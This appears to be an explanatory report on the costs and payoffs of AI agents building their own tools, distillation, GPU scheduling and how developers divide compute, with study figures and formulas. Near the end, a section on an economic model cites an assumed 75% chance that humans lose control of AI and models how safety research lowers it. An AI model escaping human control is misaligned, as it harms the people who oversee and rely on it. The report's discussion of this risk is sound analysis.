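Some tools, such as Volvo's for operating a touchscreen, become more useful as models and harnesses improve. On the Google Maps tasks, GPT-5.4 with the same tools had a success rate of 53% in the custom harness and 80% in OpenCode. The researchers also propose a library of successful and failed test runs, from which each new model could learn the expected behaviour. They think such examples would survive a change of model better than finely tuned prompts, but they haven't tested the idea.

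Tests and verified data can also help an operator benefit from falling prices. The price of any one model barely changes, so most of the savings come from switching models. Each time the operator switches, the new model may do the work badly. An operator that now spends $150 a month would spend about $1,740 over the next year if it kept the same model and the price fell by 7%. If it could follow a tenfold annual decline in prices by switching models, it would spend about $700. Tests that made those switches safe would therefore be worth up to about $1,000 in the first year, and more if prices fell faster.

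## Whether the tools that AI agents build pay for themselves

Before it builds a tool, an agent can only estimate how many resources the tool will take to set up and how many it will save. Several research groups have measured both for tools that agents built themselves. A program that carries out one recurring task from start to finish often saves as much as it took to set up within a few dozen uses. Large libraries of tools for varied work do so less often, because agents never call many of the tools but still use tokens searching through them.

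### How an agent makes a tool

To build a tool, an agent usually starts by doing the task a few times or studying examples that someone else has solved. Each run leaves a trace, a record of the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. The agent then works out which parts of the procedure stay the same and writes them as code, with the parts that vary as inputs. If users often ask it to move an alarm, for example, the tool's inputs are which alarm to move, whether to move it earlier or later, and by how many minutes.

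Next, the agent tests the code, ideally on cases it didn't see while writing it, and fixes whatever fails. It stores the working version with a short description. When a later task arrives, the agent searches the descriptions for a suitable tool and calls it with the new inputs. All these steps use tokens, including searches that find no suitable tool.

Two systems from 2023 established this pattern. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (LATM), Cai, Wang and colleagues had an expensive model, GPT-4, make tools for a cheaper one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 received a few solved examples of one type of problem, such as finding a time when everyone can attend a meeting, and wrote a Python function to solve that type. It tested the function on a few more examples and stored it with instructions for turning a new problem into inputs. GPT-3.5 Turbo then only had to fill in the inputs and run the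 function. A dispatcher determined whether an existing tool suited each new request or GPT-4 should make a new one.

On the types of problem Cai and colleagues tested, the cheap model with tools did about as well as GPT-4 solving the problems directly. The total cost was a large one-time charge for using GPT-4 plus a small charge for each problem, which corresponds to F + N × c₁ in the break-even formula.

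Wang, Xie and colleagues built the other system, *Voyager*, to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposed a goal, wrote a program to reach it, and revised the program in response to error messages and events in the game. If the program passed a separate check that it had worked, Voyager added it to a skill library. For each new goal, Voyager retrieved the programs with the most similar descriptions, and new programs could call old ones. Voyager collected about three times as many different items as earlier agents, but Wang, Xie and colleagues didn't calculate whether the library saved money.

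Jiang and colleagues classify skill libraries as a way of adapting an agent's tools while its model stays fixed. Adapting the tools costs less than retraining the model, but the model's abilities still limit what the agent can do with them.

### Programs for a single recurring task

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of building tools and the savings from using them. It tested three kinds of request in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps: following popular artists of a given genre, moving an alarm and turning off the others, and deleting songs from before or after a given year. An agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, first completed 46 requests. The same model then compiled the traces, or records of these runs, for each kind of request into a workflow, a fixed sequence of steps with branches.

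Most of the steps in these workflows are ordinary code. Where a step needs judgment, the workflow calls a small model to choose from a list, such as the genres in the music app. The song workflow never calls a model, because code can extract the year and the word "before" or "after" from the request.

On 30 new cases, the workflows succeeded every time and the agent succeeded 29 times. The median run took 0.6 seconds with a workflow and 46 seconds with the agent. These are the costs in US cents:

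| Request | Agent, per run | Workflow, per run | Making the traces | Compiling | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow artists | 0.225 | 0.002 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 50 |
| Move an alarm | 0.157 | 0.003 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 41 |
| Delete songs | 0.411 | 0 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 31 |

These counts are somewhat higher than those for Suh and colleagues' desktop programs, which broke even after 11.2 and 26.8 runs. But they include the traces as an extra expense. If the traces come from requests that users needed anyway, the only extra expense is compiling, which breaks even after 13 to 32 further requests. In elapsed time, compiling breaks even after four to seven.

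Each new case had different users and data, but its wording also appeared in the traces. The experiment therefore shows that the workflows can handle new data, but not how well they handle new wording. It also included only 24 to 27 cases of each request, too few for any of the workflows to break even.

Chundru estimates a larger saving for scripts that collect data from websites, but the evidence is weaker. Chundru calculated the agents' costs from assumed numbers of steps and tokens instead of running the agents. Chundru also works for a vendor and ran the tests on private web pages that other researchers can't check.

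In Chundru's tests of how often compiling worked, a model produced a valid script in 46 of 50 attempts at collecting business listings, 47 of 50 at identifying the software behind a website, and 8 of 10 at filling in forms. Valid scripts gave the right result 95 to 98% of the time. At these rates, about 90% of attempts at the first two tasks would lead to correct work, as would 76% of attempts at filling in forms. Failed attempts add little to the model costs, since each costs at most about 9 cents, but finding and correcting wrong results could cost much more.

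*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes the largest example in real use, a Microsoft system that handles tens of thousands of cloud network faults each month. An agent investigates each new kind of fault, using 10,000 to 50,000 tokens. After at least ten successful runs with no safety violations, the system can turn the procedure into a hybrid workflow, which uses a model only to interpret or classify information and needs 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. After at least 50 successful hybrid runs and a human review, code can replace the remaining model calls.

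Eight months after launch, workflows without a model handled about 45% of incidents, hybrids 30% and full agents 25%. The agent cost per incident had fallen by more than 70% while the number of incidents had roughly doubled, so total spending on agents must have fallen by about 40% or more.

Malik had no comparison group, so cheaper models or easier incidents might also have reduced the cost. However, the change in the mix of workflows is enough to explain the fall. The change cuts average token use by 72%, whether one uses the bottom, middle or top of all Malik's token ranges.

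Malik gives no separate figure for extracting, testing and reviewing the workflows, so it isn't clear how long they took to pay for themselves. Suppose the system handles 20,000 incidents a month, an agent uses 30,000 tokens for each, and a million tokens cost $10. A 72% cut would save about $4,300 a month. That would easily cover a few model calls to write workflows, but probably not a full-time engineer to review them. Faster repairs might justify the engineer anyway.

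### Libraries for varied work

An agent with a library of tools has to find the right one for each task, and the library may contain nothing suitable, whereas the operator of a program for a single task knows when to run it.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system called SpeedRunner in three simulated worlds. After every ten tasks, a coding agent searches the stored traces for repeated routines and failures, then adds, rewrites or deletes functions in the library. It also hides helper functions from the agent that does the tasks, which keeps the visible list short. Both agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini and learned from 200 tasks in each world.

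In BabyAI, a grid world where the agent must pick up one object and then go to another, the success rate rose from about 67% to nearly 100%, and output tokens per task fell to about an eighth. By the end, the library contained only about six functions, including one that could complete a whole mission.

Searching the traces with code helped SpeedRunner find mistakes. Some BabyAI instructions mention the second action first, as in "go to the ball after you pick up the key". The coding agent discovered this by running its draft functions on past instructions. A version that could read the traces but not run code on them missed this word order, which led to failures in 6.7% of tasks.

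Of the methods compared, only SpeedRunner became cheaper with experience in all three worlds. ASI, which adds functions but never removes them, became more expensive in every world as its library grew. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, a modified version of Voyager ended with over 1,000 functions that rarely called one another, while SpeedRunner had about 22. Huang and colleagues had removed Voyager's ability to retry a task from the same starting point, so the result may not apply to the original system.

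Removing functions can lower both cost and success rate. In another experiment, the systems learned 200 electricity tasks and then moved on to classification tasks. SpeedRunner ended with about 40 functions and ASI with about 160. When they returned to the electricity tasks, SpeedRunner's success rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than before, but its cost had fallen by 27%. ASI's success rate was 4.4 points higher, but its cost had risen by 41%. If mistakes are expensive enough, the larger library could be the better choice.

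SpeedRunner's advantage also depends on the model. With Gemini 3 Flash, it still used the fewest tokens, but a method that stored written advice instead of code succeeded more often in all three worlds. Huang and colleagues suggest that SpeedRunner moved too many decisions into code. In Crafter, it cut model calls by 94%, leaving the model few chances to respond to unexpected events.

An agent can also become more accurate after it starts building a library of tools, even if it rarely reuses them. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems for mathematics, LEGO-Prover and TroVE. Both build libraries, and their developers had reported that this made them more accurate. But the systems hardly ever reused the tools they had stored. Further experiments suggested that most of the improvement came from correcting mistakes and comparing several answers,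 which an agent can do without a library.

Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, compared three sets of tools for using websites. People had written one set, and models had written the other two. They tested five models with and without the tools, and found these success rates for three of them on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic copies of websites:

| Tools | Maker | Tools per website | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
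|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-Agent | People | 437 | 36.5% → 49.9% | 19.3% → 38.9% | 10.1% → 22.5% |
| SkillWeaver | GPT-4o | 88 | 39.2% → 37.4% | 26.0% → 27.3% | 11.0% → 13.1% |
| WALT | GPT-5-mini | 8 | 52.9% → 50.9% | 46.2% → 46.0% | 24.4% → 28.6% |

The tools written by people helped every model, but the tools written by models consistently helped only models clearly weaker than the one that made them. Even with these tools, the weaker model didn't catch up. GPT-5-nano succeeded in 28.6% of tasks with WALT's tools, while GPT-5-mini, which had made the tools, succeeded in 46.2% without them.

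Agents generally used more tokens with all three sets of tools. Only WALT's tools reduced the number of steps per task. Agents needed more steps with Hybrid-Agent's large library, which Lou and colleagues attribute to searching for, choosing and inspecting tools.

Using more tokens can still be worthwhile if the agent succeeds more often. With Hybrid-Agent's tools, GPT-5 could use up to 37% more tokens per task without using more per success. But GPT-5 succeeded less often with either set of model-written tools, so unless those tools reduced its token use, they would not pay for themselves however many tasks it did. Lou and colleagues' token counts leave out the cost of building the tools.

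These results are consistent with LATM, where the tool's maker was much stronger than its user. They are also compatible with those of García-Carrasco and colleagues, who used the same model to do the tasks and to write the workflows. Those workflows replaced the agent, whereas in Lou and colleagues' study the agent still had to read each page and decide what to do next, and had to consider the tools as well. SpeedRunner also keeps an agent in charge, but the agent can often finish a task with one or two calls, so it has much less reasoning to do.

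### Tools that an agent uses only once

An agent may also write tools only for its current task. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets an agent operate a computer through text commands and save programs as it works. On 105 long desktop tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol saved 776 programs and ran 192 of them (25%) more than once.

This figure covers reuse within a single task, so it doesn't show how many of the programs would have been useful in later tasks. It may also include programs that the agent ran again only because it had just fixed a bug.

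A program that runs once can still be worth writing. The script in the file-renaming example handles 200 files in a single run. In one of Lu and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to find medical records among the images on a computer, so it wrote a program that combined all the images into one picture, which saved it from opening them one at a time. The N in the break-even formula should count the items a tool processes, which may be far more than the number of times the agent runs it.

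Each task cost $4.40 on average, including the cost of writing the programs. In the benchmark's official result, the same model cost $13.90 per task and scored about five percentage points lower. A price cut explains a little of the cost difference, since Lu and colleagues' runs would have cost $5.70 per task at the earlier price. Their system also saves tokens by providing an image of the screen only when the agent requests one.

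To see how much the saved files mattered, Lu and colleagues told the agent not to create or edit files through commands. Its score fell from 67.9% to 55.5%, and its cost rose to $4.90 per task. The rule also stopped the agent from editing documents directly or keeping notes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of making tools.

### Narrow tools and changed inputs

Many of SkillWeaver's tools were never used in the WebArena tests. Lou and colleagues say this is because the tools were too specific, such as one that searches for products and marks them as on sale. They recommend that tools carry out short, predictable operations and leave the decisions to the agent. Agents combined at least two of Hybrid-Agent's tools in 52% of tasks, compared with 25% for SkillWeaver and 18% for WALT.

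This advice suits websites where every task is different. When the same task repeats, a tool that does the whole task saves more, as the AppWorld workflows did. An operator therefore needs to know how varied the work will be before deciding how much a single tool should do.

A tool can also be narrow because its maker saw too few examples. When García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled workflows from a single trace, the alarm workflow succeeded in only four of ten new cases and the song workflow in two. The compiler had treated details of the one example, such as the direction to move the alarm, as fixed parts of the procedure. With three traces, both workflows succeeded in all ten cases. The two extra traces cost less than a cent, so in this case they were worth getting before building the tool.

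García-Carrasco and colleagues also tried leaving the examples as text, putting all the traces into the model's prompt and asking it to write new code for each request. This succeeded in all 30 cases, but each run cost three times as much as with the agent and about 400 times as much as with the workflows, because the model had to read the traces again every time.

Short written instructions can work better than long traces. When Lou and colleagues converted SkillWeaver's tools into plain-language advice, GPT-5 did better with the advice than with the original tools or no help. They suggest that the advice showed what each procedure involved, so GPT-5 could ignore the parts that didn't fit. GPT-5-nano didn't benefit in the same way, perhaps because it was less able to apply the advice.

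Even a tool that fits its task well can fail when its inputs change. One of Malik's workflows stopped working after an update to network equipment changed the format of a command's output. The system automatically replaced it with a hybrid version, in which a model could interpret the new format, and returned to code alone after a series of successful runs. Each hybrid run used 1,000 to 5,000 tokens instead of none, but still far fewer than a full investigation. The arrangement depends on noticing the failure, and if a change leads a tool to produce plausible but wrong results, the operator may keep using it.

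### Failed builds and missing costs

The studies differ in how much of the cost of building they count:

| Study | Building costs included | Building costs left out |
|---|---|---|
| García-Carrasco and colleagues | Traces and final compile | Earlier failed compiles and human work |
| Huang and colleagues | Model calls to build and revise the library, in the dollar figures | Human work on the system |
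| Lu and colleagues | Writing and testing programs during each task | Human work on the system |
| Bai and colleagues | Model calls in every attempt, including failures | Simulation and human work on the system |
| Chundru | One model call per script | Failed attempts, approval and repairs |
| Malik | No separate figure | Not stated |
| Lou and colleagues | None | All construction of tools |

Bai and colleagues give the fullest record of failures. Their robot programs had a median cost of $6.69, but with failures included, each usable program cost an average of $55. Calculating a break-even count also requires the cost of having a model control the robot directly. They tried this only twice with the strong model, at $4.77 a run, and it failed both times.

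If direct control did work at that price, a finished program would save $4.77 per run, because it can run without a model. It would break even on its second run at the median building cost, or on its 12th with failures included. Bai and colleagues estimate that paying for the simulations would roughly double that cost, which would move the break-even point to about the 23rd run.

The break-even point depends heavily on the alternative. A cheaper model that controlled the robot directly cost 3.9 cents a run, so a $55 program would need about 1,400 runs to break even against it. But that model failed both its tests, so this is not a comparison with a working alternative.

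The $55 average also combines tasks with very different results. Four of the seven tasks produced at least one usable program each and cost $88 in total, or about $13 per usable program. The other three cost $296 and produced none, with $202 of that spent on stacking three bowls. In a later experiment, Bai and colleagues tried the bowl task three more times with about three times as many layouts for developing the program. All three attempts failed, and the experiment cost another $278, including versions made for comparison.

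An operator who could recognise such tasks early would pay much closer to $13 than to $55 for each program. The cost also depends on the standard required. Five of the 13 failed programs succeeded in at least 95 of 100 trials but failed the test because each had one to four safety aborts, such as when the robot pushed an object out of the work area. An operator who could accept those risks would have had 12 usable programs, at an average cost of $32.

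Counting failed compiles would also raise the break-even counts for the AppWorld workflows. García-Carrasco and colleagues had some failures before they settled their instructions. In one, the compiler recreated the artists it had seen in the traces and tested its workflow on this copy instead of the real app. In another, the workflow made all the right changes but never reported that the task was complete. Adding one failed compile per workflow, at the same price as the successful one, would raise the break-even counts from 50, 41 and 31 to 81, 68 and 43.

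If someone earning $30 an hour spent a minute checking each workflow, the check would cost 50 cents, several times as much as the traces and compiling combined. To break even, the workflow for deleting songs would then need about 120 more runs, the one for following artists 225 more and the one for moving an alarm 325 more.

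## Spending compute on requests or on a better system

An operator can use compute to answer requests now, or to build a system that will answer later requests better or with less compute. This choice arises in a single very large job, at a company whose agents share a few processors, and when a developer decides how much compute to put into its next model.

### Replacing a model on a large job

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can build cheap substitutes for themselves. Its benchmark, BOTTLED, gives an agent millions of items and one question to answer about each. In the first task, the agent judges how well 2.62 million products match shoppers' searches. In the second, it extracts details such as the material from product listings, 4.77 million in all. In the third, it estimates the probability that a language model wrote each of 5.62 million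 documents.

The agent has ten hours, one GPU (the kind of processor that runs AI models) and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counted double and reused input counted at a tenth. This budget is far too small to run every item through the model, so the agent has to write rules, train a small model or find some other shortcut, without ever seeing the correct answers.

Asking Claude Opus 5 about every item in the product-search task would cost an estimated $17,273. Working as an agent, Opus 5 produced answers for all the items for $26.28, but its macro-F1 score fell to 0.499, about 82% of the 0.609 it scored when asked about each item directly. Macro-F1 rewards both finding the items in each category and not mislabelling others, and it weights all categories equally. On extracting product details, the agent kept 95% of its direct score for $31.40 instead of $27,914.

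Calling the model directly costs about 0.66 cents per product. The agents' finished substitutes almost never call it, so their running cost in tokens is close to zero. If quality doesn't matter, the break-even count before GPU costs is $26.28 / 0.66 cents, or roughly 4,000 products. If the GPU rents for $2 an hour and the agent uses all ten hours, the count rises to about 7,000, which is still less than 0.3% of the job.

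The loss of quality matters much more. An F1 score doesn't convert directly into an error rate, but suppose the drop means 11 more wrong answers per 100 products. If each wrong answer costs 3 cents, the saving per item is halved and the break-even count doubles to about 8,000. At 5 cents the count rises to about 24,000, and at 6 cents or more the substitute never pays for itself. For extracting product details, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 27 cents per wrong answer, because the F1 score fell so little.

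The result also depends on what else the operator could use. Jev, a model made for cheap, repetitive decisions, would cost about $105 for the whole product-search job and scored 0.531 on a sample. Ignoring quality, the substitute built by Opus 5 becomes cheaper than Jev only after about 656,000 items, and it saves $79 on the full job. If the substitute's lower score means three more errors per 100 items, Jev is the better choice once an error costs more than about a tenth of a cent.

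Most of the ten models did worse than Opus 5. Sonthalia and colleagues express each model's average performance as a percentage of the distance between uninformative answers and perfect ones:

| Model | Asked about each item directly | Using its own substitute | Average cost of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 42% | $29.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 39% | $6.39 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 54% | 39% | $0.81 |
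| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47% | 5% | $0.22 |

Each model attempted each task twice, for 60 runs. In 48 of them, the result fell clearly below the same model's direct performance. A good direct score didn't predict a good substitute. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 0.44 when asked directly for product details, but their substitutes averaged 0.405 and 0.154. In both its runs, Sonnet 5 had used a small existing model to answer the questions without training it for the task.

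Eight runs used up their tokens before delivering a complete set of answers. To see whether the budget explained the poor results, the researchers repeated all 21 runs that had reached the token limit, this time without the limit. The number of runs below direct performance fell only from 48 to 47. In one case, though, removing the limit helped a lot, raising Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written documents from 0.713 to 0.929, which was higher than its score when asked about each document.

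### Distillation as an investment

Distillation is the standard way to make a substitute for a large model that takes less compute to run. The large model, the teacher, answers a sample of questions, and a small model, the student, trains on the answers. Sonthalia and colleagues wrote a simple script that did this with the same 5 million tokens, without an agent making any decisions. GLM 5.3 Flash labelled as many items as the budget allowed (9,412 for product search). Two small models, with 360 and 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), then trained on the labels and processed the whole job.

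In 31 of the 60 runs, the agent did worse than the better of the two students. That comparison slightly favours the script, because an operator wouldn't know in advance which student would do better, but in 21 runs the agent did worse than both. The script was also cheap, with the labels for each task costing between $0.75 and $1.50 at the study's token prices. An operator could therefore run the script first and pay for an agent only if the students do poorly on a checked sample.

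The labels are an unusual kind of setup cost, because they are also finished work. Suppose a job has N items, the teacher charges c₀ for each, and it labels n of them. Training costs R, and the student then handles the rest at c₁ each. Distillation is cheaper than using the teacher throughout when

n × c₀ + R + (N − n) × c₁ < N × c₀,

which simplifies to

N > n + R / (c₀ − c₁).

The labels add no extra cost, because the operator would have paid the teacher for those answers anyway. The break-even point is therefore the number of labels needed plus the number of further items it takes for the savings to cover the cost of training. Suppose a student needs 9,412 labels and $5 of GPU time for training, and costs almost nothing to run. If the teacher is as expensive as Opus 5, the student breaks even after about 10,200 items, 760 more than the number of labels. If the teacher charges 0.01 cents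 an item, roughly the price of GLM 5.3 Flash here, the student breaks even after about 59,000 items.

This assumes that the operator keeps the teacher's answers and has no use for labels beyond the job. If the student makes more mistakes than the teacher, the savings from using it also have to cover the extra mistakes, as in the product-search example.

### When building and serving share processors

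An agent that builds tools on a company's own GPUs may slow down the requests those GPUs are serving. In *Serve Now or Improve Later?*, Wei, Qian and colleagues (2026) designed a scheduler for this problem, LearnSched, that decides when to build. They begin with the latest time when building is still worthwhile.

Suppose demand for the tool will end at time H. If building starts at time t and takes τ, the tool will be available for H − t − τ. Requests arrive at a rate λ, a fraction a of them use the tool, and each use is worth u. (Here λ has nothing to do with the price of an error or the trust in a forecast.) If building costs C, in the same unit as u, the net value is

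λ × a × u × (H − t − τ) − C.

This is positive only if building starts before

H − τ − C / (λ × a × u).

The last term is the time the tool takes to break even. It equals the break-even count, C/u, divided by the number of uses per unit of time, λ × a.

Suppose demand will last another 480 minutes and a tool takes 60 minutes to build. Building it takes 1,200 seconds of GPU time and each use saves 3 seconds, so the tool breaks even after 400 uses. If two suitable requests arrive each minute and half of them use the tool, reaching 400 uses takes 400 minutes. To break even, the agent would have to start building within 20 minutes (480 − 60 − 400). If every suitable request used the tool, the agent could start as late as 220 minutes from now.

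Some requests may not use a tool or guidance that is available. In one experiment, agents wrote guidance to help with later programming tasks. With one serving program, the guidance was ready for 53 requests, but only 27 used it. With another, 38 of 89 did. Some tools also came too late to be worth building. Across the tests with steady, interrupted and sparse demand, LearnSched used 5,649 tokens on nine tools that never saved as many tokens as they took to build. A simpler rule, which checked only whether there was enough time left to build, used 8,711 tokens on 13 such tools.

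Whether building tools saves compute can depend on whether compute is measured in tokens or GPU time. Under steady demand, judging tools by the tokens they saved cut token use to 0.26 times the level without tools but raised GPU time to 1.86 times. Building tools took far more GPU time per token than answering requests. One likely reason is that a GPU processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel but generates new tokens one after another, and an agent building a tool writes a lot of code.

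In measurements of two types of task, the number of uses a tool needed to break even depended on whether the count was based on tokens or GPU time. For one type, the tool broke even after two uses in tokens and five in GPU time. For the other, it took three uses in tokens but 80 in GPU time, because building the tool kept the GPU busy for about 4.3 seconds and each request it replaced took only 0.054 seconds. A company that pays an outside provider by the token should use the token count, while one that owns its GPUs and keeps them fully occupied should use the GPU-time count.

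Neither count includes the value of better answers. In another test under steady demand, agents without tools got 53 of 192 answers right and on time, compared with 171 for agents that built tools under LearnSched. When Wei and colleagues replaced the token-based rule with one based on GPU time, the new rule saved 71% of GPU time but led to 32 fewer correct answers before the deadline. Whether the extra GPU time is justified depends on the value of a timely correct answer.

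### When to interrupt the building work

Building a tool can also harm users long before the tool is ready. The researchers ran background work alongside user requests on four combinations of model and serving program. With a fixed 10% of capacity for background work, no more than 1% of requests failed or missed their deadline. At 25%, more requests failed or were late in all four combinations, and at 50%, between 38% and 84% did. When the share instead shrank as soon as requests arrived, the system completed 2.7 to 2.9 times as much background work as it did with the best safe fixed share, and no requests failed or were late.

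However, returning the GPU to serving takes time. Starting the serving program from scratch took 70 seconds on average. Keeping the program in memory while the GPU did other work cut this to half a second, but used about 6.4 gigabytes more main memory and 3.7 gigabytes of GPU memory.

When restarts are slow, an agent can do better by waiting to build a tool, even one that will save more compute than it takes to build. In one simulated case, a tool needs 30 seconds of work, and an 80-second gap between busy periods is about to begin. The restart takes 70 seconds, which leaves only about ten seconds of the gap for building. An agent that uses the gap does five seconds of work, saves its progress and finishes in a longer gap soon afterwards. An agent that waits for the longer gap finishes five seconds later but avoids one restart. Waiting saves the equivalent of 70 seconds of GPU work and loses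 only 1.2 seconds' worth of benefits.

Such cases were uncommon. Wei and colleagues used their measured restart times in 1,920 simulated scenarios to compare LearnSched with a simpler rule that counted all the overhead but always did as much work as it could in each gap it used. LearnSched did better in 91 scenarios and the same in the rest, for an average gain of 1.1%. It never did better when the serving program could restart quickly. Counting the restart overhead mattered more than planning ahead. All the schedulers were given the exact timing of the gaps, which a real scheduler would have to predict.

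### Training a smaller model for longer

A developer makes a similar choice before training a model. A large model trained on less text can often match a smaller one trained on more. The smaller model takes more compute to train but less to run, so it uses less compute overall if it serves enough requests.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned this into a formula. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, and running the model takes about two. For a model with P parameters that trains on D tokens and then reads and writes V tokens for users, the total is

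6 × P × D + 2 × P × V.

The developer wants the P and D that minimise this total among all the combinations that reach the required quality. To find those combinations, the researchers used the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which predicts a model's average error at guessing the next token:

loss = E + A / P^α + B / D^β.

The constants come from earlier training runs. E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms shrink as the model gets larger or trains on more text. If P falls, D has to rise to keep the loss the same. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, used the combination of P and D that minimises training compute alone, often summarised as 20 tokens of text per parameter.

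A developer that needs the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained in this way, and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens, could instead train a 7-billion-parameter model on more text. This would cut total compute by 17%, or 1.7 × 10²² operations. The smaller model saves 12 billion operations on each token it serves, or 2.4 × 10²² in all, so its extra training must take about 0.7 × 10²² operations. The savings make up for that extra training after roughly 600 billion tokens. A developer that expects to serve fewer should train the larger model, or one between the two sizes.

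The best model size falls as demand grows. A developer who wants to match a 7-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 100 billion tokens should train a 6-billion-parameter model on 1.18 times as much text. To match a 30-billion-parameter model and serve 10 trillion tokens, the developer should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28% of the total compute.

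The developer has to forecast V before training begins, and obsolescence makes that difficult. If a better model replaces the 7-billion-parameter one after it has served 300 billion tokens, the compute saved by serving the smaller model will have offset only about half of the extra training compute. The scaling law may also overestimate the benefit of extra training. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models kept improving, but more slowly than a law fitted only to ordinary training runs would predict. Very small models may therefore need more extra training than the formula suggests.

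Sardana's formula assumes that the model answers each request once. Many systems now have a model try several times, which gives small models a further advantage. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) chose the number of attempts, k, together with the number of parameters, P, and training tokens, D. They set one limit on training compute, 6 × P × D, and another on the compute for each token served, 2 × P × k. With the second limit at 140 billion operations, a 70-billion-parameter model gets one attempt and a 7-billion-parameter model gets ten.

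If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose the large model has a 50% chance of solving a problem in one attempt. A small model that solves it 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so it is the better choice. At 5% per attempt, that chance falls to 40% and the large model is better. Longer training and a larger model both raise p, the chance of success per attempt, but only the larger model reduces k, the number of attempts that fit in the compute budget.

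Roberts and colleagues fitted this trade-off to 106 models on eight tasks. The best models were much smaller than they would be under Chinchilla's rule and were trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. New models trained this way did better than those that followed the rule, and the advantage remained after further training on example answers. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the results for large models are extrapolations. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user benefits only if there is a way to pick out the right attempt, such as a test that the code must pass. The case for a small model and many attempts is weaker when answers are hard to check.

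### How developers divide their compute

The formulas above count only the final training run, but most of the compute for a new model goes to experiments and runs that are never released. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research compute in 2025 as the estimated cost of the final runs for the models they released that year. This spending hardly affects the choice between a small model and a large one, since either would need most of the same research, but it matters a great deal for whether the whole investment pays off. For ten models with a cost estimate, lifetime revenue at a 60% margin came to a median of 2.6 times the cost of the final run. That is a good return on the run alone but would not cover research costing ten times as much. However, most of the estimates are low-confidence,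 and some of the research will also benefit later models.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference (running models for users). The inference figure is derived from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on research compute and $8.0 billion on inference, including $4.5 billion for paying users. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

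### What research is worth to customers

Two economic models from November 2026 examine this division of compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a developer gives a share x of its compute to capability research, a share s to safety research and a share i to customers, with x + s + i = 1. Capability, A, starts at 0, when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, and ends at 1, when it surpasses human experts in every field. It grows at the pace

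dA/dt = φ(A) × (x × K)^ε.

K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months. The function φ(A) is how productive research is at capability level A, and it rises tenfold from start to finish because better models help with the research. The exponent ε is 0.5, so halving the research share cuts the pace at a given moment to 71% of what it was.

Gan starts from a reference case in which research gets 50% of compute, safety 5% and customers 45%, and capability reaches 1 after 18 months. Reaching that level takes a fixed total of research capacity. Since capacity grows with the square root of compute, it doubles every 12 months. With a constant research share x, the time to finish, T, therefore satisfies

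2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

If the developer halves its research share to 25%, T is 22.1 months, a delay of only 4.1 months. The delay is short because the developer does more of its research later, when it has more compute.

The model measures customer services by the square root of the compute customers get, multiplied by the quality of the AI model, which also rises tenfold. Suppose the developer gives customers the 25 percentage points of compute it takes from research, raising their share to 70%. They get about 25% more services at first, but the AI model improves more slowly, so the gain averages only about 3% over the first 18 months. In the reference case, capability research then ends, and customers get the finished AI model and 95% of all compute. With less research, they wait another four months for both. By the time the slower developer finishes, its customers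 have received about 21% less in total than in the reference case, or 15% less if customers could never use more than 70% of the compute.

On these assumptions, research is a good investment even for customers who care only about services. But the gain depends on quality rising tenfold and on research ending, which frees its compute. The calculation also leaves out risk. The scenario assumes a 75% probability that humans lose control of AI during the 18 months. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range that starts at 25%.

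Gan mainly asks where compute for more safety research should come from. A regulator wants to minimize the probability of catastrophe while limiting the services that customers lose. If customers can lose about two months' worth of services, and the compute for those services goes to safety research, safety's share of compute can rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Spending more of the safety compute early lowers it further, to 51%, because early knowledge makes every later stage safer.

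Taking the compute from capability research gives safety research more time but makes customers wait longer for the finished model. At that limit, it is better to take compute from customers if they will be able to use more than 63.5% of all compute once capability research ends. Otherwise, it is better to take it from research. This answer depends on the assumptions. If research already gets more than 64% of compute, slowing it delays the model so little that research should give up the compute in either case. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its research share may be above 64%, since paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% also includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be lower.

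### Research as a race

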